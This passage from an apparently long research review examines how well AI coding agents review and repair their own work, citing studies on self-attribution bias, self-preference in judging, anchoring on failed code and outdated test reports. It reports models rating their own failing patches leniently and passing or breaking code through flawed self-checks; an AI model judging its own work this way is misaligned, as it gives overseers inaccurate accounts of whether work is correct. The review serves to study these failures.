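The score was F1, which combines the share of planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of its reports that matched a planted error. A fresh session with only the finished work scored 28.6%, and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A fresh session that also included the original request scored 23.8%. The second review in the original session scored lowest, at 21.7%, and its gap from the fresh session with only the finished work was statistically significant.

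The first version of the paper made a broader claim, that the fresh session also beat a single same-session review and that the ranking held in all three runs. Song later re-examined the records and found that the fresh session had come first in only one run. Most of the findings recorded for one of the other runs also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so Song excluded that run and withdrew the broader claim. Song had reviewed the paper itself in two fresh sessions, which found 25 errors, but the incorrect statement about the ranking was still published.

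Language may have affected even the surviving result. The work was in Korean, and the model reviewed it in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh ones. English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring software, which compared keywords with Korean descriptions, may have given its English reports too little credit. Song now advises only that people who want a second review should start a new session for it.

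An experiment on real bug reports gives clearer evidence of leniency. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench tasks and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. They then ran the official tests and calculated how often a passing patch would get a higher rating than a failing one. This happened 99% of the time when the model rated its patch in a new conversation, 92% when it did so in the next turn of the original conversation, and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Rating in the same conversation raised scores mainly for patches that failed.

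The cause seems to be the work's position in the conversation, combined with the model having actually written it. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the same position, the ratings stayed at 99%. In a related test with insecure patches, telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch barely changed its rating. An instruction such as "pretend someone else wrote this" is therefore unlikely to help as much as starting a new conversation.

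This may explain why Song found so little difference. The errors in that study were planted, so the model had not made them and then missed them. If models are lenient mainly toward their own mistakes, planted errors will understate the benefit of a fresh session. However, 99% is remarkably high for reviewers that cannot run the code, and far above what Xiang and colleagues' reviewers achieved. The drop between conditions is probably more informative than the absolute level. Khullar and colleagues also measured only ratings, so their experiment does not show how many patches a revision would have fixed or broken.

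### Does the blind spot still exist?

Tsui calls models' weaker correction of errors in their own answers the self-correction blind spot, and measures it as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is the model's own ÷ success rate when the error is the user's)

A value of zero means the source of the error makes no difference. The 64.5% average came from models without special training in reasoning. Models with that training had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning they did slightly better when the error was their own. For example, Llama-3.3-70B had a blind spot of 69% on altered GSM8K solutions, while a version of it trained on long reasoning examples had one of −3%.

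Tsui attributes the difference to the models' training data. Ordinary training conversations contain very few words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", whereas reasoning examples contain many. Training a small model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. The blind spot therefore looks like a learned behavior that training can largely remove, and the 64.5% figure should not be applied to a modern agent that reasons before it answers.

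Such an agent can still be biased when it judges its finished work. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, yet Khullar and colleagues found that it rated its own failing patches higher in the original conversation. Tsui's test measures whether a model recovers from an error as it continues an answer. In a review, the model judges work it has already presented as complete, and recovering well from errors mid-answer evidently doesn't guarantee a sound verdict.

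Models may also favour their own work when comparing it with others'. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this on LiveCodeBench programs, using a ratio where 1 means no favouritism. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judging models recognised as their own. It also stayed above 1 for the programs whose text the judges found most predictable, so familiarity with the style does not fully explain the bias. The bias matters most when an agent chooses between its own draft and another model's revision.

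Removing favouritism would not by itself make the verdicts accurate. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures bias by comparing a judge's approvals with the results of tests. By that measure, a judge that approves five faulty programs and rejects five correct ones has no bias, even though all ten verdicts are wrong.

### A new context, a different model or a stronger one

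Reviewing the same GPT-5.5 drafts raised the number of problems solved by 15 when GPT-5.5 was the reviewer, working in a fresh context, and by 21 when Opus was. This rough comparison suggests that most of the improvement did not require a different or stronger model. It may not have required a fresh context either, but Xiang and colleagues did not run a same-session review for comparison.

The six additional problems could reflect Opus's greater ability or its tendency to miss different errors from GPT-5.5. Difference alone was not enough, because the same two models differed just as much when GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's drafts and made them worse. Xiang and colleagues connect this with earlier work by Olausson and colleagues on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, in which the largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's programs.

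Differences between models mattered more in a larger study, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025). It compared 37 models as judges of their own answers, answers from related models and answers from unrelated ones, on tasks in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, but not programming. For each pairing, the study calculated how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the full set, which is the improvement a system would approach if it kept generating answers until the judge accepted one. Models gained least from judging themselves and most from judging unrelated models. The more similar two models' answers were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted.

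However, part of that advantage may come from the mix of answers. A strong model judging its own answers has few errors to find, and those are likely to be difficult ones. When it judges a range of unrelated models, many of the answers are weaker, which leaves more room for improvement and probably makes them easier to reject. A fairer comparison would give each judge equally difficult answers from both sources. Gorbett and colleagues' true-or-false experiment is another reason for caution, because pairing models from different families made their errors less alike but hardly reduced the number that both missed.

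Lu and colleagues also suggest that strong models gain little from self-review because they have already checked their answers several times while producing them. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models, compared with 1 to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Their explanation agrees with Xiang and colleagues' guess about Opus, although such phrases are only a rough sign of real checking.

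In *Review Beats Planning*, Miller (2026) had a small model specialised in code write Python functions and a larger general model review them. The reviewer reported bugs and the writer made the changes, without running the code. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, the score rose from 78.0% to 87.8%. The larger model scored 84.1% when it wrote the functions itself, so the pair appears to have done better than either model alone. But Miller turned on the larger model's extended reasoning only for reviewing. With reasoning on, it might have matched the pair by itself.

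The same arrangement raised the score on a second set of problems by only 2.3 points, from 67.5% to 69.8%. Miller attributes the smaller gain to the problem descriptions, which include detailed explanations and worked examples in HumanEval+ but typically only one line and a single check in the second set. Asking the larger model to write extra examples and unusual cases before the review left the score at 69.8%. The two sets differ in other ways, but the result is plausible, because a reviewer that doesn't know what the user wanted can't work it out by inventing more examples from the same short description.

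## Experiments in which the reviewer can run the code

A reviewer that can run a program can test whether it works instead of relying on reading alone. One wrong output proves that the program is faulty and gives the reviewer an input for tracing the fault. A passing result is a reason to leave the code alone. Both results depend on having a test that exercises the fault and has the right expected answer.

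### What a failing test reveals

Some error messages nearly identify the cause of a failure. Python reports the name and line of an undefined variable, for example, but when a program runs and returns a wrong value, the reviewer learns only the actual and expected values.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the error messages from their own failed programs, for up to four rounds of repair. On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77% of the programs with undefined names, 66% of those with syntax errors and 45% of those with wrong outputs. *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) found a wider gap on the same benchmark for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, which fixed 50 to 67% of undefined names, depending on the set-up, but only 4 to 24% of wrong outputs. Wrong outputs were the most common failure for every model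 Arimbur tested, and they are probably even more common in the finished draft of an agent that has already run its code.

All seven models Arimbur tested improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, partly because of a formatting problem. Its reasoning text sometimes interfered with the software that extracted the program, which lowered its first score and left more to repair.

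A failing test can also indicate where to look. One standard method compares the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing tests. If F tests fail, and a given line runs in f of the failing tests and p of the passing ones, its suspicion score is:

f / √(F × (f + p))

Fault localization gives a score of 1 to a line that runs in every failing test and in no passing test. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) applied this method to 488 failing programs written by three models of 26 to 32 billion parameters. With the tests an agent would normally have, the method produced a usable location for only 44 programs (9%), mainly because 212 programs passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones, which left no failure to analyse.

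Jha then used a much larger set of tests, which a working agent would not have, and located suspect lines in 177 programs. The models rewrote either those lines or a passage of the same length elsewhere in the program. Rewriting the suspect lines succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, against 1.1% for the other passage. Knowing the location probably helps, but the difference was not significant for any single model, so the experiment is not conclusive.

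### Repair or a fresh attempt

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) introduced Self-Debugging, the best-known early method. After a prompt with a few worked examples of debugging, the model looks at the results of running its program, explains the code in plain language and revises it. This improved accuracy by up to 12% where tests were available. On database queries without tests, explaining the code improved accuracy by 2 to 3%. Self-Debugging also matched or beat baselines that generated more than ten times as many programs.

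Olausson and colleagues (2023) disputed that kind of advantage in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*. Their objection, similar to Huang and colleagues', was that the calls used in a repair loop could instead generate several independent programs. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) summarises their finding as showing that self-repair often did no better than the extra samples. According to Arimbur, GPT-4 benefited substantially from repair in that study, while GPT-3.5 often failed to improve.

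*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that three rounds of criticism and rewriting take seven model calls, so the fair comparison is with seven independent answers. In its experiments on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of calls. The paper used the most common of the sampled answers, whereas experiments on code usually count a problem as solved if any attempt passes the tests.

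#### Testing the feedback against a placebo

Verma separated the effect of feedback from the effect of trying again. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 short Python tasks from the MBPP+ benchmark, with up to eight retries after a failure. In one condition, the model received only the original task again. In a placebo condition, it also received its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong, but no information about the fault. The remaining conditions added the test output, with or without an instruction to diagnose the failure in words first.

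| Model size | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Failed program and notice | Test output added | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, test output appears to add 12.2 points compared with a single attempt but lowers the score by 6.1 points compared with fresh attempts. Test output did not do significantly better than the placebo at any model size, so most of the gain over a single attempt seems to have come from making a second one.

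Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring, meaning that a model shown its failed program tends to write it again. Of the retries made this way, 33 to 68% were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14% of fresh ones. Adding solutions from other tasks to the prompt did not lower the score, which suggests that the prompt's length was not the cause. The penalty was smaller for models with better first attempts, falling from 13.8 points for the weakest model tested to 1.9 for the strongest. This makes sense, because a better first attempt is a better starting point for a repair.

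İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found more value in the test output. The experiment used models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and covered 290 task-model pairs in which eight earlier attempts had all failed the visible tests. Fresh attempts solved 26 of these. Models shown only the failed program solved 8, those also given facts from the test run solved 26, and those given generic advice instead of the facts solved 11. Real test results therefore made up for the harm of showing the failed code, but they did not beat starting again. The advantage of facts over generic advice reversed in a small second sample, so the disagreement with Verma remains open.

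#### Larger models

Fresh attempts also did better in Jha's comparison. Of the 177 programs with a suspect location, 40 were for problems that only fresh attempts solved, and 3 were for problems that only edits at the suspect lines solved. A fourth model, from another company, showed the same pattern, with 25 for fresh attempts and 0 for edits, but one of the original three showed no clear difference. An edit used about a seventeenth as many output tokens (the units of text a model generates) as a fresh program, but one fresh attempt succeeded more often (10.1%) than 16 edits combined (6.8%).

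However, Jha's edits were unusually restricted repairs. The model had to fill a gap, typically one line long, without seeing the failure message, and in 48.9% of attempts it put back exactly the text that had been removed. A coding agent can read the message and change any part of the code. With only the tests an agent would have, the result was 10 to 2 in favour of fresh attempts, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

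Arimbur's results are the main evidence on the other side. With up to five attempts per HumanEval problem, repair solved more problems than fresh attempts for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%). The two methods tied for Qwen3 32B, and repair solved fewer for Llama 3.1 8B (76.8% against 79.9%). Each difference is six problems or fewer out of 164. Arimbur also ran repair with the model's randomness switched off and the fresh attempts with it on, so the feedback was not the only difference. Repair used fewer tokens, partly because it stopped at the first success, while the fresh attempts used all five samples.

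These results roughly fit the anchoring explanation. Seeing the failed program hurts weak models, makes little difference at around 7 billion parameters, and may help models that are somewhat stronger. Jha's results are the exception, perhaps because the edits were restricted. For code repair more generally, *ReCode* (2025) reports that self-repair needed 15 calls to reach 35.0% accuracy, while independent sampling needed 11, though the paper's purpose was to promote a third method.

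*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), the most recent comparison, mainly concerns code quality. Kadam tested ten techniques on one leading closed model and three open-weight models, with equal budgets of 4, 8 or 16 calls. The baseline generated several programs and chose among them with the help of a static analyser, software that flags likely problems without running the code. On measures not used to make the choice, the baseline matched or beat self-refinement in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, and did the same against a separate reviewer agent.

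In Kadam's experiments, almost every technique lowered accuracy on HumanEval+ for the two models with the highest first-attempt scores. A loop that returned analyser warnings to the model lowered it by up to 9.94 points, even though the loop checked revisions against the visible tests. On contest problems published after the models' training ended, no technique detectably changed correctness. Kadam suspects that HumanEval+ was in the training data. Scores on it are also close to the maximum, which leaves little to fix.

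#### What equal-cost tests leave out

The experiments by Verma, İşcan, Jha and Arimbur all repair programs known to have failed. Most also use the scoring tests to decide when an attempt has succeeded. Like the answer key in the early reasoning experiments, this protects correct programs from revision, so β doesn't affect the result. Fresh attempts also benefit from this scoring, since a developer with five programs and no hidden tests would still have to choose one.

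Starting again may also be less attractive on longer tasks, because it discards sound work. Jha cites a study by Luan and colleagues of 536 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. Intervening at a point suggested by the symptoms repaired 20.15% of the failures, while rerunning without guidance repaired 6.90%.

### When the program is already right

McAndrews measured what happens when the loop continues after a program passes its tests. When the loop stopped at the first pass, Llama 3.2 3B went from 76 solved HumanEval problems to 93 after three rounds of refining its own code. When it didn't stop, the model broke 33 of the 76 programs that had been right at the start. Across four set-ups with three forced rounds each, 11 of the 12 rounds broke more programs than they fixed, and the other broke as many as it fixed. A small model specialised in code broke 14% of its correct programs,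 against 43 to 62% in the other set-ups. These counts come from single runs of models far weaker than those in current coding agents, but they suggest that much of the benefit of a test result comes from letting the harness stop once the code passes.

Gao and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on 30 HumanEval tasks with five random seeds and six kinds of feedback, forcing it to make three revisions in each of the 900 runs. The drop from 82.0% to 67.3% described earlier occurred in the 150 runs with full, up-to-date error reports. Accuracy after the three revisions was 70.0%, 70.0% and 72.0% with only a current pass or fail result, and 68.7%, 68.7% and 70.7% with no feedback. Detailed reports thus gave a large advantage after one revision, but the next revision eliminated it. More rounds made little difference with the other kinds of feedback. By the end, 16% of the runs with full reports had produced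 a correct program and lost it, compared with 8% of those with a pass or fail result.

#### Outdated error reports

Feedback in those runs affected which programs became correct, so it is hard to compare fairly how often correct programs later broke. Gao and colleagues therefore selected one wrong and one correct program for each of 27 tasks and gave the model these same programs with different feedback. With five seeds, there were 135 trials in each condition. They ran the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model and then with a 14-billion-parameter one.

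| Feedback | Wrong programs fixed, 7B | Correct programs broken, 7B | Wrong programs fixed, 14B | Correct programs broken, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pass or fail | 105 | 0 | 115 | 4 |
| Current error report | 113 | 5 | 120 | 4 |
| None | 97 | 0 | 126 | 10 |
| Neutral text of similar length | 105 | 2 | 119 | 17 |
| Report from the old, wrong program | Not tested | 12 | Not tested | 34 |

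The outdated report was the most harmful condition for both models. In the cipher example, this report still gives the correct expected output but wrongly implies that the current shift of 4 is the bug. The smaller model changed the shift back to 12 in all five trials. The larger model did not make this mistake on the cipher, but outdated reports led it to break correct programs in 12 of the 27 tasks, compared with 4 for the smaller model.

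For the larger model, the gap between outdated and current reports was 22.2 points, with a 95% interval of 8.9 to 37.0. Of Gao and colleagues' 12 planned comparisons, only this one remained significant after correction. Some of the harm may come simply from having more text in the prompt, since neutral text broke 17 programs.

The other rows are partly consistent with Verma's finding. The larger model fixed the most programs when it had no feedback, so it didn't need the report to make repairs. If the report helped, it did so by leading the model to leave correct programs unchanged. Those counts give a break-even accuracy of about 97% with current reports and 93% without feedback. Both figures are probably too high for general use, because the researchers chose tasks that the smaller model had already repaired.

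With current reports, the smaller model broke five programs, each time by replying "STATUS: DONE" without any code. Each missing program counted as a failure in the experiment, but an agent that edits files would have left the correct version in place.

Coding agents can easily have outdated test reports. The output of every test run stays in the prompt, so if the agent edits a file after its last test run, the most recent result describes an older version of the code. Gao and colleagues propose attaching a fingerprint of the code to each report and rejecting the report if the code has changed. In a replay of their records, this check would have caught all 12 and all 34 of the breakages in the bottom row. Rerunning the tests just before the review would serve the same purpose.

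### Protecting a version that works

Gao and colleagues also tested a harness that protects correct code by accepting a revision only if it passes an additional set of tests. Otherwise, the harness keeps the last version that passed. They compared it with an ordinary loop in 540 runs using the 7-billion-parameter model. Each run had up to three steps, and half of the starting programs were correct.

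The ordinary loop broke 13 of 135 correct programs, and the guarded loop broke none, but the guarded loop fixed fewer wrong programs, 93 against 100. If those rates held elsewhere, the guard would leave more programs correct whenever at least about 35% of first drafts were correct, which is true of most current agents on most tasks. However, all 13 breakages came from three tasks, so the 35% estimate depends heavily on those tasks.

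The guard failed the test that Gao and colleagues set in advance. The guard had to reduce the number of wrong programs the agent submitted as finished, without lowering the share of runs that ended with a correct submission by more than 5 points. Wrong submissions fell from 1 to 0 in 270 runs, too few to show whether the guard reduced them. Correct submissions fell from 219 to 211, and the interval for that change extended to a loss of 8.5 points.

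The next experiment used 24 real bugs from nine Python projects and four different models, with a similar set of safeguards switched on or off. No effect was significant, but each run was limited to 15 actions, and only 27 of 1,152 runs ended in an accepted solution. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether safeguards help agents that can fix such bugs. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the system accepted six wrong solutions, all from runs with the safeguards on, because those solutions had passed the safeguards' own tests.

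### Tests compared with more reviewers

Gao and colleagues used the 900 recorded runs to calculate what would have happened under different rules for accepting a program. When the model's own declaration was enough, the system accepted a program in 99.8% of runs, and 29.5% of those programs were wrong. When the program also had to pass the visible tests, 2.4% of accepted programs were wrong. The share of runs ending with an accepted, correct program rose from 70.3% to 77.8%, because a failed test made the agent continue instead of stopping.

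The 2.4% is flattering to the tests. HumanEval's visible and hidden tests are similar, whereas 43% of Jha's failing programs passed everything visible.

Gao and colleagues also compared models as reviewers, setting each one's threshold so that it accepted 70% of revisions. Of the accepted programs, 5.0% were wrong when the reviewer was a fresh session of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 4.1% when it was a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, and 24.0% when it was DeepSeek-Coder, from a different family. But many of the 2,700 revisions were identical. When the researchers counted each distinct program once, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose to between 39% and 47%, so the reviewers were much worse at judging unfamiliar programs than one would conclude from the first figures.

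The two Qwen models tended to accept the same wrong programs. The correlation between their errors was 0.64, and they jointly accepted 6.0 percentage points more of the wrong programs than independent reviewers would have. The correlation between the larger Qwen model's errors and DeepSeek-Coder's was only 0.02, but DeepSeek-Coder made so many more mistakes that its independence was of limited use. The intervals around both correlations are wide.

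### Tests the agent writes itself

Developers often ask for behaviour that no existing test covers, so the agent has to write its own test. To do that, it must work out the right answer, which is the same problem it faced when writing the code. Shinn and colleagues noted that a wrong test can pass incorrect code or fail correct code.

Small error rates add up when there are many tests. If 5% of tests have a wrong expected answer and the errors are independent, a correct program run on ten tests has a 40% chance of failing at least one. The errors in a real set of tests are probably related, which lowers that chance but makes it more likely that several tests will support the same wrong revision.

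*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that revising code based on the results of self-written tests worked poorly on basic tasks, and that bias in the tests made the results inconsistent between easy and hard problems. Arimbur reports that the gains for a 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval were small or negative. Feedback from inside the run, such as the values of variables at intermediate steps, worked better on both basic and competitive problems. One likely reason is that the model can check each step against the task without trusting a predicted final answer.

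Newer models still wrongly flag correct programs. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 and three other models 182 LiveCodeBench problems and up to 20 rounds of correction. GPT-5.2 solved about 114 problems at the first attempt. TextGrad, a method based on the model's own criticism, wrongly flagged a correct program at some stage on an average of 113 problems. ConTested, which relies on tests written by the model, did so on 105.

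TextGrad still raised GPT-5.2's score from 62.7% to 69.9%, so most of its false rejections cannot have resulted in a broken program. All four models scored lower with ConTested than without correction. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for example, fell from 27.4% to 16.2%. Dong and colleagues point out that the original ConTested used a stronger model or a person to repair the tests, while their version used the same model throughout. This makes the comparison unfair to ConTested, but their setup is close to that of an agent reviewing its own work with its own tests.

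ExeCRE estimates which of a model's own answers can be trusted. The model writes ten simple, slow solutions to each problem, because these are easier to get right than fast ones. The system runs them all on hundreds of random inputs and estimates each solution's reliability from the pattern of agreement and disagreement. A plain majority vote can fail when programs with different bugs return the same wrong output, so the estimate gives less weight to programs that seem unreliable across all the inputs. If the best solution scores at least 0.95, its outputs become the expected answers for new tests. Otherwise the system uses only the tests supplied with the problem, as it did for about half the problems with DeepSeek-V3.2.

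With GPT-5.2, this reduced the number of problems with false rejections to 14 and raised accuracy to 72.8%. That was 2.9 points higher than TextGrad, a modest gain for such a large drop in false rejections. ExeCRE also needs ten extra programs per problem, and Dong and colleagues did not test whether putting the same effort into fresh attempts would have worked as well.

The method has trouble with mistakes that all ten solutions share. Dong and colleagues found that it adopted a wrong solution in about 10% of cases where all the wrong solutions behaved alike. But every one of those cases included at least one correct solution, so the figure doesn't cover tasks that the model misreads in the same way all ten times, where all ten programs would agree on the wrong answer.

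## Before-and-after tests on real repositories

In a real project, a coding agent often works from a bug report that omits a lot of detail, and usually no existing test exposes the bug. The repair rate, α, and the breakage rate, β, could therefore be very different from the rates for short programs.

### GPT-5.5 reviews its own patches

Zhai and colleagues ran the largest direct test. GPT-5.5 wrote a patch for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and then reviewed it, at least sometimes in the same conversation. For the review, the model had written procedures, developed from the researchers' work on formal proofs, for checking a program's assumptions and tracing its execution. The instructions prohibited running tests at either stage, so the model reviewed its untested drafts only by reading them. The benchmark's hidden tests then scored the patches from before and after the review.

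| | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Right draft | 405 | 2 |
| Wrong draft | 8 | 85 |

The review repaired 8 of 93 wrong drafts (α = 8.6%) and broke 2 of 407 right ones (β = 0.5%), raising the score from 407 to 413 out of 500 (81.4% to 82.6%). At these rates, break-even accuracy is about 94.6%.

With only ten changed outcomes, these figures are imprecise. If fixes and regressions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur 11% of the time (p = 0.11). An exact 95% interval for that split gives a break-even accuracy of about 78% to 99%. The drafts started at 81.4%, within that range, so the review could truly make results slightly worse.

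Both rates are far lower than the 64% and 7.2% from Xiang and colleagues' experiment, in which the same model reviewed its own contest programs. One likely reason is that their reviewer had to return a whole program, while the reviewer here could leave the patch unchanged and usually did. Errors in a large project may also be harder to fix just by reading the code, particularly if the model misread the bug report at first and does so again during the review.

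The break-even figure is above the accuracy of most current agents on this benchmark. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu ran 18 recent models on SWE-bench Verified (*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, 2026), and the best solved 89.4% of the tasks it attempted. At Zhai and colleagues' rates, a review would raise that model's score by about half a point. The true gain would probably be smaller, because a stronger model's remaining errors are likely to be harder to repair.

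#### The two regressions

In one regression, on the documentation tool Sphinx, the review removed the part of the draft fix that formatted several parameters separately. In the other, on the algebra library SymPy, the review added a check that read a variable before the program had given it a value.

Both reviewed patches still passed all the existing tests the benchmark tracks for those tasks (40 for Sphinx and 25 for SymPy) and failed only the test for the reported bug. Rerunning the existing tests would therefore not have caught either mistake, but running an example from the bug report probably would have.

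Zhai and colleagues' tracking record had wrongly marked both tasks as solved, which gave the reviewed version 415 passes. They found the error by checking the saved test reports and rerunning the four patches. Without that correction, the study would have shown eight fixes and no regressions, with a p-value of about 0.008 instead of 0.11.

### Edits to patches that already worked

The review changed about one in five of the patches that passed the official tests both before and after it (86 of 405). Zhai and colleagues examined these edits for signs that the drafts had faults the tests missed.

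| Evidence of a fault in the draft | Patches |
|---|---|
| A test confirmed it | 9 |
| A test ran but did not settle whether the behaviour was a fault | 3 |
| Reading or reasoning by hand only | 48 |
| None that qualified the patch as a candidate | 26 |

The confirmed faults were mostly in unusual cases. One Sphinx draft mishandled the comma that Python requires in a one-item tuple, and a draft for xarray, a library for labelled arrays, failed when a dimension had length one. These repairs were worthwhile but made up only about a tenth of the edits. The researchers ran new tests on nine cases in which an earlier report described running the code, and confirmed six. The 48 cases based only on reading the code have weaker evidence, so tests would probably confirm a smaller share of them.

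Many patches that pass the official tests probably contain faults. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted results from SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark. Those tests rejected 18.6% of the passing patches from 39 agents. At that rate, about 75 of the 405 patches would have a fault that the official tests miss. The review's 86 edits may have repaired some of these faults and introduced others, but nobody has run the stronger tests on the patches from before and after the review.

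Shen and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer that can run code finds these faults. They gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches for Django, a web framework, that all passed the official tests. Of these, 55 were wrong and 35 were right by the team's corrected labels. Each model reviewed every patch in a fresh session at low, medium and high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. No combination of model and effort accepted fewer than 45%.

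Across all 810 reviews, the models rejected wrong patches 41% of the time and correct ones 9% of the time. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six passing Django patches is wrong. At that rate, roughly half of the rejections would fall on correct patches. These figures may understate the reviewers' accuracy, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require what the failing test checks. But the models were reviewing other agents' patches, and models tend to be more lenient when they judge their own in the same conversation.

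#### Asking the agent to remove unneeded code

A review can also aim to make a patch smaller. Goel and colleagues took patches that had passed, removed one block of changed lines at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as needed if the tests failed without it. If the tests still passed, they also compared how the program behaved with the block, without it, and with the developers' own fix.

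On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were not needed to pass the tests. Among the unneeded blocks examined further, 89% changed what the program did, for instance by raising an error on a nearby input. Human developers left slightly more unneeded code, so the problem is not unique to agents. Of the code an agent wrote while revising a fix, 29% was unneeded, compared with 25% of the code in its first fix. Revision added little to the problem, but these were ordinary runs without a separate review pass.

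Goel and colleagues then asked 17 of the models to justify each part of their finished patches and drop whatever they could not justify. Of the code blocks the models dropped, 65.7% were unneeded, but the models found only 35.5% of all the unneeded blocks. The removals broke 1.8% of the patches that the researchers retested.

An automatic method removed a block of code whenever the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. This method found 67.3% of the unneeded code but broke 10.9% of the patches, mainly by removing code for behaviour that none of those tests covered. The models' own judgment was therefore safer here, though it left most of the unneeded code in place.

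### Different instructions and a different reviewer

The 500-task study had no comparison with an ordinary review, so it cannot show whether the kit helped. Zhai and colleagues made that comparison on an earlier, smaller set of 45 selected tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a draft for each task, and two separate reviews started from the same conversation and patch, one with the kit and one without special guidance. Of the 44 tasks with complete results, the drafts solved 33, the reviews with the kit 33 and the ordinary reviews 32.

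| | Tasks solved | Average time for the review | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 33 | – | – |
| Ordinary review | 32 | 597 seconds | 45,898 |
| Guided review | 33 | 828 seconds | 62,529 |

The kit made the review 39% longer and increased its output tokens by 36%. The 44 ordinary reviews took more than seven hours of running time in total, and the guided ones took about ten. Neither kind of review raised the number of tasks solved, and the one-task difference between them is too small to show which is better.

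*Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) found in a small test that review by another company's model did not help. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each wrote two patches for each of 12 real issues from five projects in C#, JavaScript and Python, and the other model reviewed them. The reviewer saw the changes but could not run anything. The model that wrote the patch then decided which comments to accept and could revise the patch.

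Of 48 planned runs, 40 finished. Four patches passed the hidden tests both before and after the review, and the other 36 failed both times. The drafts had little chance of passing because the writer received only the title for nine of the 12 issues, and none of those patches passed. A reviewer can't repair a patch when neither model was given the requirements. With only four correct drafts, the experiment also provides almost no evidence of how often such a review breaks working code.

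### Reviewing again or trying again

Mohsin and colleagues tested an agent that could read the repository, run tests and revise its patch in up to three review passes. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a much weaker model than GPT-5.5. They compared the review passes with other uses of extra computing on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A step in the table is one interaction between the agent and its environment.

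| Procedure | Tasks solved | Total steps | Steps per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 189 | 41,332 | 219 |
| One attempt and up to three reviews | 184 | 189,371 | 1,029 |
| Blind retries | 213 | 139,632 | 656 |
| Independent retries | 221 | 130,564 | 591 |
| Eight attempts | 234 | 275,943 | 1,179 |
| Search guided by tests with and without the patch | 264 | 132,697 | 503 |

The reviewed runs used 4.6 times as many steps as the single attempts and solved five fewer tasks. The two rows come from separate runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance rather than to reviews breaking patches. But a substantial benefit from reviewing should have been visible with 500 tasks.

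The agent's edits suggest why there was none. It tried an average of 1.10 places in the code and 1.31 different edits per task over the draft and three reviews. If the first patch was in the wrong place, the reviews almost never moved it, while retries had a better chance of starting somewhere else.

However, more attempts help a user only if the agent can pick out a good one. On 270 of the tasks, at least one of eight attempts by the same model was right 46.7% of the time, but the patch the model selected was right only 33.5% of the time, barely better than its single-attempt score of 31.9%. The table's total for eight attempts is 46.8%, so it may include successes that a user would not have received.

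The search in the last row used its checks to choose where to look next, and dropped a location if the agent's test passed both with and without the patch. When Mohsin and colleagues removed this comparison, the share of tasks solved fell from 52.8% to 47.4%. Checks seem more useful when a failure sends the agent to a different part of the code, rather than only prompting another look at the same patch.

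Training can also make the model a better judge. Mohsin and colleagues rewarded it for writing tests that caught incorrect patches. On a fixed set of patches, training raised the share of incorrect ones it rejected from 70.0% to 87.4% and the share of correct ones it accepted from 68.0% to 80.0%. Using the trained model only to select among the original model's patches raised the success rate on the 270 tasks from 31.9% to 36.5%. But the trained model still rejected a fifth of the correct patches in the fixed set, which would be a high false-alarm rate for a reviewer that changes whatever it rejects.

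### What running the tests adds

Zhai and colleagues' agent could not run tests, but an experiment by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gives some reason to doubt that tests would have made its review much better. In *To Run or Not to Run*, they ran three agents on 200 bugs, with and without permission to run project code. Half the bugs came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of the benchmark.

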